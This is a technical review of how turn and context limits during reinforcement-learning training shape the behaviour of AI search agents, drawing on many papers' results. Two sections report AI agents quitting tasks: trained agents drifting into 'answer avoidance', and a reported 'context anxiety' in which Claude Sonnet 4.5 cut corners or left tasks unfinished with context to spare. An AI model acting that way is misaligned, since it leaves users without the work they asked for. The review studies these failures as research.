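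The small model that Jayadas and colleagues trained is an example of the other extreme, since at first it gave no valid answer in nearly three-quarters of its attempts. Masking would have left few attempts to learn from, and would have removed any direct pressure to finish when the agent most needed to learn to do so. The positive result for masking comes from a case between these extremes, where 10 to 15 per cent of attempts were truncated. A developer who masks can track the truncated share during training. If it grows, the agent probably lacks the pressure that kalomaze describes.

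Whether to exclude a truncated trajectory also depends on what caused the truncation. *SWE-Master* masks attempts that failed because of a fault in the server or the software container, since the agent could not have prevented it. The case for exclusion is similarly strongest when a research agent reaches its time limit because a website stopped responding. It is weakest when the agent repeats one search until its turns run out, because a better agent would have stopped or tried something else.

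Developers can detect some of these loops automatically. *Long-MDR* looks for identical searches and for queries that share most of their words. Nong and colleagues deduct 0.05 for each repetition they detect, up to a total of 0.5. A developer could use such checks to penalise the loops and mask the other truncated attempts, though neither recipe does this. The checks would make mistakes. In the life-ring attempt, for example, the agent was still trying variations on the same few queries shortly before it found the hotel.

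If the agent can give a reasonable answer when its turns run out, the system can score that answer, so there is less need to exclude truncated trajectories. Halving the reward for a correct answer given at the limit, as in *SWE-Master*, would still give the agent a reason to finish early. It would also reduce the reward for a lucky guess, which matters more in search than in coding because a short answer is easier to guess than a working repair.

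## Do tight limits teach agents to stop too early?

An agent that gets no reward if it reaches its turn or context limit before answering has a reason to answer early. Sometimes answering early is the right decision, so a short search doesn't by itself show that the limit has made the agent worse.

### When an early answer is the best choice

Suppose an agent has a candidate answer that is right with probability $g$. It can give that answer now or use another turn to search. With probability $q$, the next turn overflows the context and the attempt earns nothing. Otherwise, the turn has a 10 per cent chance of finding the right answer. If it doesn't find it, the agent faces the same choice again with the same candidate answer.

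Answering now earns $g$ on average, if a right answer earns 1. Searching for one more turn and then answering earns

$$(1-q)\,(0.1 + 0.9g)$$

The agent faces the same choice at every turn, so if one more turn isn't worthwhile, several more aren't either. Stopping is therefore best when

$$g > (1-q)\,(0.1 + 0.9g), \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{0.1\,(1-g)}{0.1 + 0.9g}$$

If the guess is right half the time, the threshold is 0.05/0.55, or about 9 per cent, and at that risk per turn the context lasts about 11 turns on average. If the guess is right a fifth of the time, the threshold is 0.08/0.28, or about 29 per cent, and the context lasts three or four turns on average. An agent should therefore stop with a fair amount of room left if its guess is good, but search almost to the end if its guess is poor.

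The same habit hurts accuracy when the limit is higher. If the risk of overflow were only 1 per cent per turn, an agent that searched until it found the answer would be right about 91 per cent of the time. An agent that had learned under a tight limit to stop and guess would still be right only 50 per cent of the time. The example shows how a policy that is sensible in training can do badly in use, although it favours long searches by assuming that the chance of success never falls.

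One comparison in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) comes close to this set-up. It trains agents on tasks where they must gather information over several steps, and cuts attempts off at random with a fixed probability at each step. According to the paper, probabilities of 20 and 50 per cent were too strict on one task because they can end attempts before the agent has explored enough. A different cutoff rule on the same task worked best at settings that cut off few attempts.

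### The same agent with half the context

Nong and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on research agents. They trained two agents from Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, one with a context limit of 128,000 tokens and the other with a limit of 64,000. Both had the same tools and rewards, and both dropped older tool responses from their context.

With 128,000 tokens, the agent kept writing long responses, and its tool use rose gradually before levelling off. With 64,000, attempts repeatedly hit the length limit, and then response length and tool use fell sharply. Reward fell to near zero, as did entropy, which measures how varied the agent's choices are. The table compares the results, in per cent, with those of the original model.

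| Agent | Valid answers | XBench | WebWalkerQA | BrowseComp-ZH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 87.60 | 51.1 | 32.0 | 36.4 |
| Trained with 64,000 tokens | 66.97 | 22.8 | 15.6 | 12.8 |
| Trained with 128,000 tokens | 99.88 | 59.8 | 35.9 | 38.5 |

The agent lost more than half of its original accuracy on all three benchmarks when trained under the lower limit. By the end of training, it had little chance of recovering because its entropy was near zero. At that level, attempts at the same question are nearly identical and tend to get the same reward, so they contribute almost nothing to the update.

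The stopping example explains only part of this. An agent that stops early for good reason still gives its best guess, but a third of this agent's attempts ended without a valid answer, which gets no reward under any limit. Nong and colleagues describe the pattern as premature termination under context pressure. The pattern looks more like training collapse than a cautious policy.

Their reward included a bonus for tool calls, intended to encourage long searches:

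$$R_{\text{effort}} = \min(0.005\,N_{\text{tool}},\ 0.15) \times R_{\text{acc}}$$

Here $N_{\text{tool}}$ is the number of tool calls and $R_{\text{acc}}$ is the reward for the answer, at most 0.9. For a fully correct answer, the bonus is 0.045 after 10 calls and reaches its maximum of 0.135 after 30. Because the bonus is multiplied by the answer reward, an agent can't earn it by making pointless calls and then answering wrongly. For the same reason, the bonus couldn't help the 64,000-token agent once its answers had stopped earning any reward.

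One more call adds a bonus of at most 0.0045 to the reward for a right answer, while an overflow loses the whole reward. An agent that already had the right answer would therefore gain from another call only if the risk of overflow were below about 0.5 per cent.

Another part of the reward may have encouraged short attempts. It deducts 0.1 for an answer that isn't in the required format and 0.2 for unfinished reasoning. Unless the system's minimum reward cancels these deductions, a truncated attempt scores less than a short wrong answer, so training would favour the short answer in a group with no right answer.

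### How far the comparison can be trusted

Nong and colleagues don't specify what context limit they used when testing the agent trained with a 64,000-token limit. Their results table labels the agent 64K, and their discussion suggests that it had the same limit in the tests. If so, its low scores reflect both what it learned in training and truncation during the tests.

Truncation during testing can't explain the whole gap on XBench, though. About 33 per cent of attempts had no valid answer. If the share was similar on XBench and all of those attempts would have been right with more tokens, accuracy would have risen from 22.8 to 55.8 per cent, still short of 59.8. Response length and tool use also fell during training. Testing the same agent with 128,000 tokens would show how much of the damage was permanent.

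It is also unclear what was filling the context. In tests, the agent trained with a 128,000-token limit finished with an average of 19,303 tokens in its context, and 95 per cent of its attempts finished with no more than about 28,300. Nearly all of them would have fitted into 64,000. The training system may have counted tool responses towards the limit even after removing them. The agent averaged 54.9 tool calls, which would add up to about 95,000 tokens at about 1,700 per call, the average for the version that keeps everything. That total would exceed the lower limit but not the higher one. In that case, the experiment would concern the total amount an agent may read rather than the size of its context. Alternatively, attempts may have been much longer early in training.

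Nong and colleagues report no repeated training runs. They tested each agent eight times per question, which makes the scores more reliable but doesn't show whether a second training run with 64,000 tokens would also have collapsed. Training can fail temporarily by chance. Jayadas and colleagues repeated every run with three random seeds, and in one run accuracy collapsed between steps 130 and 190, then recovered to its best level by step 210.

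### A small agent that searched less and improved

The limit was much tighter for Jayadas and colleagues' small model, which reached the maximum of 8,192 tokens in about two-thirds of its first attempts. But their agents mostly learned to finish within it, and became far more accurate.

The experiments compared three rewards. The first gives credit only for an exact match with the reference answer. The second gives credit for word overlap (F1), and the third does the same but also gives 0.1 for a well-formed answer that shares no words with the reference. By the end of training, the share of attempts that hit the token limit had fallen to about 1 per cent with both F1 rewards, but was still between 10 and 36 per cent with the exact-match reward. The table shows the longest run for each reward, from the first step to step 310. The last row compares the untrained model with each run's best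 checkpoint on seven sets of test questions.

| Measure | Exact match | F1 | F1 with 0.1 for format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per attempt | 6.5 to 6.2 | 6.6 to 3.4 | 6.5 to 4.3 |
| Tokens per attempt | 6,380 to 6,031 | 6,435 to 3,694 | 6,360 to 4,730 |
| Attempts without a valid answer | 72% to 37% | 72% to 1% | 72% to 1% |
| Test accuracy | 9.2% to 31.8% | 9.2% to 35.2% | 9.2% to 30.9% |

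Jayadas and colleagues suggest that the token limit acts as a hidden length penalty. None of the rewards depends directly on length, but an attempt that hits the limit has no answer to score, so shorter attempts earn more on average. The effect should be weaker with the exact-match reward, because a wrong answer earns nothing, the same as an attempt that hits the limit. In the stopping example, F1's partial credit raises the value of a guess, so the agent should stop at a lower risk of overflow.

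The evidence for this explanation is only correlational. In all six F1 runs, reward was lower when more attempts hit the limit, with correlations between −0.44 and −0.52. In the exact-match runs, the correlation ranged from −0.20 to −0.50, so the expected difference was clear in only one of them. The team didn't train an agent with a different token limit. They point out that the model's earlier training may have favoured concise tool use.

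The shorter searches saved computation but probably didn't cause the gain in accuracy. In seven of the nine runs, checkpoints that made more tool calls tended to be more accurate. This could mean that the agents sometimes stopped a little too soon, although checkpoints differ in many other ways.

In tests on multi-hop questions, the exact-match agents' main weakness was failing to finish. About 22.8 per cent of their attempts ended without a usable answer, compared with 12.7 per cent for the F1 agents and 5.0 per cent for the agents with both F1 and the format reward. Among completed attempts, all three types of agent did best with two searches, and there the exact-match agents were the most accurate. They would have gained more from learning to stop sooner than to search for longer.

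### Agents that stop giving answers

An agent can also end an attempt without answering even when it is well within its limits. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in the *Search-R1* set-up. Training with an F1 reward was unstable. When the score dropped sharply, so did the share of attempts that contained an answer, while accuracy on answered questions stayed roughly the same. They call this answer avoidance.

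They attribute it to missing and wrong answers both earning zero, which means the agent can drift into giving no answer and avoid reasoning. The equal scores explain why training does little to correct this drift, but not why it starts. F1 is never negative, so guessing can raise the reward but never lower it, and the agent earns no reward for saving effort. Some other instability in training probably starts the drift.

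To fix this, they deducted 0.1 from the score of any attempt with no answer and 0.1 from any with no search. The table shows the average exact-match percentage across seven question sets.

| Reward in training | 7B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39.1 | 28.8 |
| Exact match | 42.2 | 29.7 |
| F1 with both deductions | 42.9 | 32.1 |

Xu and colleagues introduced the two deductions at the same time, so it is unclear how much each contributed. A deduction of 0.1 creates little extra pressure to guess. In the stopping example, it would lower the thresholds from 9 to 8 per cent and from 29 to 21 per cent. A penalty of 1 would lower them to 3 and 6 per cent, and would also tend to reinforce wrong guesses.

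Jayadas and colleagues used a plain F1 reward with no such protection, yet their agents didn't stop answering. The researchers tested that reward only with GRPO and on a much smaller model, and they don't establish what triggers the collapse.

Nong and colleagues' 64,000-token agent also produced short attempts with missing answers, so in some respects its behavior resembles this failure more than sensible early stopping. A similar collapse can happen without any change of limit. Sun, Li and colleagues (*One Policy, Any Budget*, 2026) trained the AnySearch agent with at most five searches per question. When they removed the part of the reward that checks the format, the reward began to fall at around step 175, and response length and entropy dropped abruptly. With the format reward, training under the same budgets remained stable. Short responses and low entropy alone therefore don't show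 that a context limit caused the collapse.

### Telling haste from efficiency

*Q-RAG* (2025), which trains an agent to retrieve passages from long texts, counts a stop as too early if the agent has not yet collected all the passages it needs for a question, and too late if it keeps retrieving after it has them. The agent stops when the estimated value of another retrieval falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces late stops but increases early ones, and accuracy falls quickly if the threshold is too high.

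This method requires a list of the necessary passages, which developers rarely have for questions on the open web. Without one, they can still compare changes in the length of attempts with changes in accuracy and in how often the agent gives a valid answer. Nong and colleagues' final agent wrote an average of 6,124 tokens per attempt, 38 per cent fewer than the 9,947 written by the model it started from. It was also more accurate on all three benchmarks and almost always gave a valid answer.

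That agent still averaged about 55 tool calls, so it didn't save tokens by giving up early. The token count covers only what the agent wrote, not what it read. Some of the saving may have come from fewer mistakes, since the share of failed tool calls fell from 12.8 to 2.0 per cent.

The same agent can be efficient in some attempts and stop too early in others. *KARL* (2026), a paper on training agents to search for knowledge, describes an attempt in which the agent found the right answer at step 7 and then made more than ten further searches. Reinforcement learning seems to have reduced this redundant checking. But some attempts became shorter because the agent committed to an answer on partial evidence, and in one it stopped after 13 queries without an answer. The paper links that last failure to difficult reasoning and proposes extra training on arithmetic and tables, so a higher turn limit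 might not have helped.

Average length alone doesn't show these differences. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), a study of reasoning under token limits, instead estimates the probabilities that a model will have finished correctly, finished incorrectly or not finished within a given budget. For a research agent, a drop in unfinished attempts would be good if correct answers replaced them, but a sign of hasty guessing if most of the added answers were wrong.

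Sun and colleagues tested directly whether rewarding efficiency makes an agent stop too soon. AnySearch gets a bonus only for right answers, both for leaving part of its search budget unused and for using fewer searches than other right answers in the group. The bonus is proportional to the share of the group's attempts that are right, so it is smaller on hard questions.

AnySearch and an agent trained without the bonus each answered about 12,600 multi-hop questions, with up to five searches per question. AnySearch got 417 questions right that the other agent missed, and got 77 wrong that the other agent answered correctly. In 41 of those 77, it had stopped with searches left. Early stopping therefore lowered its accuracy by at most a third of a percentage point relative to the other agent, while its overall accuracy was 2.7 points higher. This estimate leaves out questions that both agents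 got wrong, some of which AnySearch might have solved with more searches.

Adjusting the bonus to each question's difficulty seems to matter. When Sun and colleagues kept it at full strength on every question, accuracy fell from 37.5 to 35.4 per cent. The agent also gave slightly fewer correct answers per search (0.328 against 0.342), so it lost accuracy without searching more efficiently.

### Showing the agent its budget

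An agent can't weigh the risk of running out of budget if it doesn't know how much it has left. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests a simple remedy that needs no training. The remedy, called Budget Tracker, gives the agent initial advice on spending its budget and, after each tool response, a count of the calls used and remaining.

Without the tracker, an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about 14 searches on BrowseComp when it had 100 available, and fewer than 1 per cent of its attempts reached a limit of 50. It often stopped with plenty of calls and context left because it judged that its answer was sufficient or that it was stuck. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a general-purpose model, so an agent can stop early without having gone through research-agent training with a tight limit.

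With the tracker, accuracy rose from 12.6 to 14.6 per cent. With the tracker and only 10 calls of each type, the agent scored 12.8 per cent, about the same as the plain agent scored with 100. Liu and colleagues found gains for all three models they tested on all three search benchmarks, though several were no larger than the variation between runs.

The tracker helped even more when the budget was tight. On 500 software-repair tasks with a limit of 50 tool calls, the plain agent used 46.0 calls on average and solved 36.8 per cent. The agent with the tracker used 45.7 and solved 55.4 per cent. With a limit of 70, the plain agent solved 63.0 per cent, so the lower limit had evidently been cutting off useful work. The tracker probably helped the agent finish in time, the opposite of its effect on the agent that stopped searching too soon.

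Sun and colleagues trained AnySearch with a similar display, then removed it. In the first phase, the agent saw its remaining budget at every turn, while the total fell from five searches to one. In the second, it learned only the total at the start and had to keep count itself. An agent trained with the display throughout did worse in tests without it, whereas AnySearch did no better when the display was restored.

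AnySearch also made some use of search budgets larger than any it was trained with. On the Bamboogle question set, its accuracy rose from about 40 per cent with five searches to about 42 per cent with eight, while an agent trained with the *Search-R1* method levelled off at around 37 per cent. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so the gain is only two or three questions. Counting five searches is also much easier than tracking 100 turns or 128,000 tokens.

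Another option is to make the stopping decision outside the model. In Fang, Hu and colleagues' *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026), a controller chooses at each step whether to search, split the question into parts or answer. It estimates the benefit of each action relative to how much of the budget it uses, and penalizes further searching when the budget is tight. It also holds back answers that seem premature and requires a minimum number of searches for some multi-part questions. The method improved results overall across four sets of multi-hop questions, and the search penalty contributed most of the gain. Unlike in the stopping example, the controller has to estimate the value of another search from signs such as missing evidence and repeated steps.

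### When a visible limit makes an agent hurry

Knowing about a limit can also make an agent hurry. Fortune (2025) reports that researchers at Cognition, an AI company, saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 make quicker decisions as it neared its context limit. Sometimes the model cut corners or left tasks unfinished even though it had plenty of context left. Developers call this behaviour context anxiety. Anthropic, which made the model, also describes it in *Scaling Managed Agents*.

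*Lost in Context* (2026) links concern about running out of context to poor estimates of how much work remains. Models that gave up on a problem because of this concern overestimated the tokens they would need by about 24 per cent, while models that attempted the problem without expressing it underestimated by 19 per cent. In the stopping example, an agent that overestimates the risk of overflow will give its guess too soon, even if it knows exactly how much room is left.

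There is little evidence that tight limits in training teach agents to stop too early. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026), models that could shorten their own context were told to consider doing so only when it was 85 per cent full. Without that instruction, one model, Kimi, typically first shortened its 128,000-token context when it was only 29 per cent full. The paper suggests that training models to keep their contexts short may contribute to this. However, it doesn't compare models trained under different limits, and shortening the context early isn't the same as abandoning a search.

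If reaching the limit won't end the attempt, developers can tell the agent so. Anthropic recommends explaining in the prompt that the system will shorten the context automatically and that the model should not stop early. That may not be enough, because in Anthropic's tests with Sonnet 4.5, summarising earlier material didn't fully solve the problem, and Anthropic had to start a fresh agent with notes on the work so far.

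### Forcing an answer at the limit

Forcing an answer removes the reason to stop early in a more direct way. If an overflow earns $v$ instead of nothing, the threshold in the stopping example becomes

$$q > \frac{0.1\,(1-g)}{0.1 + 0.9g - v}$$

The system can make the agent give its current guess when the context overflows. If that guess earns full credit, $v$ equals $g$ and the threshold rises to 100 per cent, so the agent never gains by stopping early. With half credit, as in *SWE-Master*, the thresholds rise from 9 and 29 per cent to 17 and 44, so the agent can search for longer before the risk becomes too great.

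However, a forced answer can be right for reasons that have little to do with the search. Liu and colleagues tested agents on BrowseComp-ZH, a set of difficult questions in Chinese, and made them answer if their budget ran out. Their more elaborate agent, which also plans its searches and checks its answers, scored 29.8 per cent with a budget of only three calls per tool. The Gemini model behind this agent scored 27.8 per cent with no tools. Rewarding forced answers to such questions in training would mostly reinforce searches that had contributed little, because the model could often have given the same answer from memory.

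## Is it better to start with a low limit and raise it?

A staged limit starts low and rises during training. It is meant to save compute on early attempts while still letting the agent learn long searches later. In the few direct comparisons, staged limits usually beat fixed limits that were too low or too high, but most of those comparisons didn't test a fixed limit somewhere in between.

### Why a beginner may need fewer turns

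In *Long-MDR*, Tang and colleagues argue that an untrained agent makes poor use of a high turn limit. Once it has lost the right direction, extra turns mostly add a long series of weak searches to an attempt that will fail anyway. Those turns take as much computing time as useful ones and provide little information about which early decisions were good. Under a low limit, the same computing time allows more attempts, and a larger share of each attempt consists of decisions the agent can learn to improve.

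The numbers in this invented example show how the best limit could change during training.

| Agent | Turn limit | Attempts that succeed | Average turns per attempt | Successes per 1,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 25 | 10% | 18 | 5.6 |
| Early in training | 75 | 12% | 40 | 3.0 |
| Later in training | 25 | 20% | 16 | 12.5 |
| Later in training | 75 | 40% | 28 | 14.3 |

Early in training, the low limit gives nearly twice as many successes for the same number of turns. Later, when the agent can use the extra turns, the high limit gives more. Counting successes understates the value of the high limit, because its few extra successes tend to come on hard questions where the agent would otherwise learn nothing.

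Starting with a low limit also risks teaching the agent to answer early, which it may keep doing after the limit rises. A staged schedule therefore works only if the agent still varies its behaviour enough to discover that longer searches now earn more reward.

Three recipes for search agents raise the limit in this way.

| Recipe | First stage | Second stage | Third stage | When the limit rises |
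|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentGym-RL* | 5 turns | 8 turns | 10 turns | every 100 training steps |
| *WebExplorer* | 50 turns, 64,000 tokens | 75 turns, 96,000 tokens | 100 turns, 128,000 tokens | as attempts become more complex |
| *Long-MDR* | 25 turns | 50 turns | 75 turns | at steps 6 and 16 |

### Five turns, ten turns, or both

In *AgentGym-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison on search questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions with a search engine, without any prior demonstrations. With a fixed limit of 10 turns, reward rose quickly and then collapsed as the agent's searches became redundant and repetitive. With a fixed limit of 5, training was stable but reward levelled off. The run that raised the limit in stages improved more slowly at first but ended with the highest reward.

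On the test questions, the staged agent scored 38.25 per cent and an agent trained without stages scored 34.00. The original model scored 18.75, so most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning itself. Agents trained in stages also scored higher in the paper's four other environments, which include a simulated science laboratory and realistic websites. Their lead ranged from 2.0 to 6.5 points across all five environments.

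More stable training would explain the staged agent's gain on search questions better than a newly learned ability to search deeper by using ten turns. The scores are consistent with a test set of 400 questions, which would make the agent's lead 17 questions. Fourteen of those come from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, where most questions ask for a single fact. On the four sets that require the agent to link several facts, it gained only three questions out of 250 and did slightly worse on two of the sets.

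A later version of *AgentGym-RL*, submitted to a conference, tests seven schedules on the same task.

| Turn limits | Steps per stage | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 8, 10 | 75 | 37.8 |
| 5, 8, 10 | 100 | 38.3 |
| 5, 8, 10 | 125 | 38.5 |
| 3, 8, 13 | 100 | 36.8 |
| 8, 10, 12 | 100 | 37.6 |
| 5, 10, 15 | 100 | 39.1 |
| 5, 7, 9 | 100 | 37.8 |

All seven beat the unstaged agent's 34.0, so the staged result was not a lucky run, though the unstaged agent's score could still have come from an unlucky one. Repeated GRPO runs can differ considerably. *ZipRL* (2026), a recipe for agents that compress their context, reports a standard deviation across runs of 0.035 to 0.064, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1.

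The schedule that starts at 8 turns makes the collapse at 10 harder to explain. It raised the limit to 10 turns at step 100 and to 12 at step 200, yet it scored 37.6. If 10 turns are too many early in training, it is surprising that 8 are not. Either the collapse depends on a narrow threshold or chance played a large part in it.

Xi and colleagues also compare the staged run only with fixed limits at the two ends of its range. A fixed limit of 7 or 8 turns might have avoided both the ceiling and the collapse. *ZipRL* compared fixed training limits of 5, 20 and 30 turns and did best with 20, the middle value. The best fixed limit depends on the model and the questions, since three of the four methods in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* did best with 4 turns.

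### *WebExplorer* raises both limits together

The *WebExplorer* agent started from Qwen3-8B. Liu and colleagues first trained it to imitate about 13,000 successful searches, then used reinforcement learning on about 12,000 questions. They raised the limits as its attempts became more complex, but they don't report a threshold for raising them or the training steps at which they did so.

During reinforcement learning, the average number of tool calls rose from about 11 to just over 16, and the average attempt grew to more than 40,000 tokens. Accuracy rose on all seven benchmarks. The table compares the agent with its starting point, the version trained only on demonstrations.

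| Benchmark | After demonstrations | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-en | 7.9 | 15.7 |
| BrowseComp-zh | 21.3 | 32.0 |
| GAIA | 43.7 | 50.0 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 47.5 | 53.7 |
| Frames | 72.6 | 75.7 |
| WebWalkerQA | 59.8 | 62.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 16.0 | 17.3 |

The largest relative gain was on BrowseComp-en, the original English BrowseComp, where long searches matter most. But Liu and colleagues report no run with fixed limits, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the schedule and how much from reinforcement learning in general. ASearcher's largest agent also learned to search for longer under a fixed turn limit.

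The context limit probably mattered more than the turn limit in this schedule. At every stage, the two limits allowed 1,280 tokens per turn, but by the end of training the agent was using about 2,500 tokens per tool call. At that rate, a typical long attempt would have filled its context halfway to the turn limit. The schedule therefore raised the practical limit from about 25 calls (in 64,000 tokens) to about 51 (in 128,000), while the stated turn limit rose from 50 to 100.

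### *Long-MDR* and its run with 75 turns from the start

Tang and colleagues kept the context limit at 128,000 tokens and raised only the turn limit. They also trained their agent by imitation first, on about 27,000 demonstrations that averaged some 25 useful rounds of searching. The first limit of 25 turns therefore roughly matched the average search in those demonstrations.

The recipe also gives the agent help from a teacher, a larger model with 27 billion parameters. The agent writes its own attempts, and the teacher estimates how likely it would have been to write each token. For an attempt that is not fully correct, each token $a_t$ then gets an extra advantage of

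$$A_t^{\text{teacher}} = \operatorname{clip}\!\left((1-r)\left[\log \pi_T(a_t) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t)\right],\, -2,\, 2\right)$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the agent that wrote the attempt and $r$ is the attempt's reward. Training encourages tokens that the teacher finds more likely than the agent did and discourages those it finds less likely. The factor $1-r$ makes the correction stronger for worse attempts. Unlike a single score for 25 turns of work, this gives the agent feedback on every token.

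In the main run, the teacher helped for only the first five steps. Tang and colleagues also trained an agent with a limit of 75 turns from the start. Its early scores on a validation set, BrowseComp-V³, were close to those of an agent limited to 25 turns, but then declined. Tang and colleagues conclude that a large initial limit has little early benefit and that it is better to start with a lower one.

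Starting with a low limit is well supported. If 75 turns give about the same early accuracy as 25, a developer may as well start with 25, which takes less compute. The later decline is weaker evidence for raising the limit, because the runs also differed in how long the teacher's guidance lasted.

| Run | Turn limit | Teacher guidance | Validation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 25, then 50, then 75 | steps 1 to 5 | improved |
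| Ten-step experiment | 25 | steps 1 to 10 | good at first, then declined |
| Fixed high limit | 75 | apparently throughout | similar at first, then declined |

Both agents that kept the teacher got worse, including the one with a limit of 25 turns. Tang and colleagues cite the ten-step experiment as their reason for stopping the guidance early. Prolonged guidance could also explain the decline at 75 turns. The main run dropped the teacher and doubled the turn limit at the same time, at step 6, so its later improvement could have come from either change. A run with a 75-turn limit throughout and five steps of guidance would separate the two effects.

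The time saved was also modest. Steps took about ten minutes each, so the five with the lowest limit saved less than an hour of the run's nearly ten hours of collection, unless the agent early in training would have been much slower with 75 turns than it was later.

### A higher test limit can look like learning

The main run scored 42.3 per cent in its last validation test, which allowed 75 turns, and 35.7 per cent in the formal tests, which allowed 50. Tang and colleagues mention the 75-turn limit only for the last point on their validation curve, which suggests that earlier points had a lower limit. If so, part of the curve's final rise would be due to the higher limit.

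The turn limit used in testing can even change how much reinforcement learning seems to have improved a model. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares trained models with the models they started from under several turn limits. The trained models had a clear lead when given many turns, but with few turns the lead shrank and on some tasks reversed, even where the tasks could still be solved within the limit. The paper suggests that training mainly improves abilities that help over many turns, and that the trained agent's individual steps may be no better.

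With a staged schedule, testing each checkpoint under its current training limit would exaggerate progress, because later checkpoints would have more turns and also be better able to use them. Testing every checkpoint at both 25 and 75 turns would show how much the agent had improved at each length.

The agent's tool use gives only limited support to the idea that it learned to use more turns as the limit rose. The average rose from 14.3 calls to 21.7, still below the first limit of 25. An average can hide a minority of attempts that needed far more, such as the successful one that used all 75 turns, but most attempts left most of the added turns unused.

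### When the agent stops exploring

Even with a staged limit, the *Long-MDR* agent's entropy fell sharply around step 20 while its reward stopped rising, and it began to repeat a narrow set of searches. Some loss of entropy is healthy, since an agent that has learned what works should become more confident. Tang and colleagues call the loss a collapse when the agent becomes predictable while it could still improve.

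Long searches make the problem worse because small changes in the odds at each turn compound. If an agent picked its most probable action 90 per cent of the time, only 12 per cent of its 20-turn attempts would consist entirely of those actions. If it did so 99 per cent of the time, the share would rise to 82 per cent. Most attempts at a question would then follow the same path, apart from differences in what the tools return, and the agent would have little to learn from them.

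To detect a collapse, the system tracks moving averages of entropy, $\bar H$, and of the answer score, $\bar a$. At step $u$, it compares them with their values $w$ steps earlier:

$$\bar H_{u-w} - \bar H_u \ge \delta_H \qquad \text{and} \qquad |\bar a_u - \bar a_{u-w}| \le \delta_a$$

If a large fall in entropy and a flat score both persist for several checks in a row, the system goes back to a checkpoint from before the collapse and restores the model's weights and the optimiser's state. It then resumes training with a stronger entropy bonus and a learning rate cut from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶.

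In the main run, the system returned to step 20 and repeated steps 21 to 25. Entropy eventually recovered, the agent drifted from its reference model more slowly, and it scored higher on validation than the original continuation had. The intervention seems useful, but it was tried only once, changed two settings together, and also sampled new attempts. The new branch's final score is the one measured with 75 turns.

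The agent collapsed within about five steps of reaching its highest limit, although Xi and colleagues present staged limits as a protection against collapse. The teacher, the schedule and the rescue all contributed to the final *Long-MDR* score, but nobody has measured how much each one did.

### Letting successful attempts set the limit

All three schedules leave the developer to decide when to raise the limit and where to stop. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic Horizon*, replace that decision with a rule. The system records the lengths of the last 100 successful attempts and finds their 90th percentile, $P_{90}$, the length within which nine-tenths of them finished. It then updates the turn limit $K$ after each training step:

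$$K_{\text{new}} = 0.9\,K + 0.1\,(P_{90} + 10)$$

The extra 10 turns give the agent room to try something longer than it has managed so far. The limit moves only a tenth of the way to the target at each step, so a few unusual attempts don't change it much. With a limit of 10 and a 90th percentile of 10, the target is 20 and the limit rises to 11. With a limit of 50 and a 90th percentile of 20, the target is 30 and the limit falls to 48. Unlike the other schedules, this one can correct a limit that started too high.

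Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps such as email and shopping, and on BFCL, which tests agents on calling software functions. Neither involves web research. They compared the rule with two fixed limits and two schedules that depend only on the training step. The table gives average success rates in per cent, with the standard deviation over three runs for the 7-billion-parameter model. The 14-billion-parameter model was run once per setting.

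| Turn limit in training | AppWorld, 7B | BFCL, 7B | AppWorld, 14B | BFCL, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 15 | 21.5 ± 2.1 | 66.9 ± 1.8 | 56.6 | 68.8 |
| Fixed at 50 | 31.1 ± 3.1 | 60.4 ± 4.5 | 65.8 | 64.1 |
| 15, 20, 30, 50 | 37.3 ± 2.9 | 55.8 ± 3.7 | 60.1 | 70.5 |
| Steady rise from 10 to 50 | 36.2 ± 2.5 | 69.1 ± 2.2 | 67.5 | 70.2 |
| Set by successful attempts | 39.5 ± 2.4 | 71.6 ± 2.0 | 77.9 | 73.6 |

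Raising the limit steadily beat both fixed limits in all four columns. The four-stage schedule beat the limit of 50 in only two, and it scored lowest of all on BFCL with the smaller model. Starting low therefore doesn't always produce a better agent. The adaptive rule scored highest in all four columns, although with the smaller model its lead over the best schedule was small compared with the variation between runs.

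Another table in the same paper gives a different ranking. The highest success rates on AppWorld with the smaller model were 56.9 per cent for the adaptive rule, 56.5 for the fixed limit of 50, 50.4 for the steady rise and 49.5 for the four stages. To reach 50 per cent, the adaptive rule needed 36 million tokens, the fixed limit 50 million and the steady rise 74 million. If the main problem were agents wasting tokens early in training, the steady rise should have needed fewer tokens than the fixed limit, but it needed more.

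Neither table includes the most natural comparison, a fixed limit of 30 turns, which would have been a strong competitor. Zhang and colleagues also trained agents with fixed limits from 10 to 80 turns, and performance on AppWorld climbed from about 17 per cent at 10 turns to about 60 per cent at 30, then stayed level up to 60 turns. The steadily rising limit averages 30 turns over the run and reaches 50 only at the last step, so some of its advantage may come from spending most of training at sensible limits, whatever their order.

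The rule removes the need to choose a schedule, but it has its own settings, and success rates differed widely between them. The agent succeeded on 39.5 per cent of AppWorld tasks with 10 extra turns, compared with 12.1 per cent with 5 and 25.9 per cent with 15. Zhang and colleagues describe the gaps between neighbouring settings as comparable to the variation between runs, but gaps of 14 and 27 points are far larger than the standard deviations they report. The settings of 10 and 15 ended with nearly the same limit, about 28 turns. Either the path to that limit has a large effect, or individual runs vary much more than the three repeated ones did.

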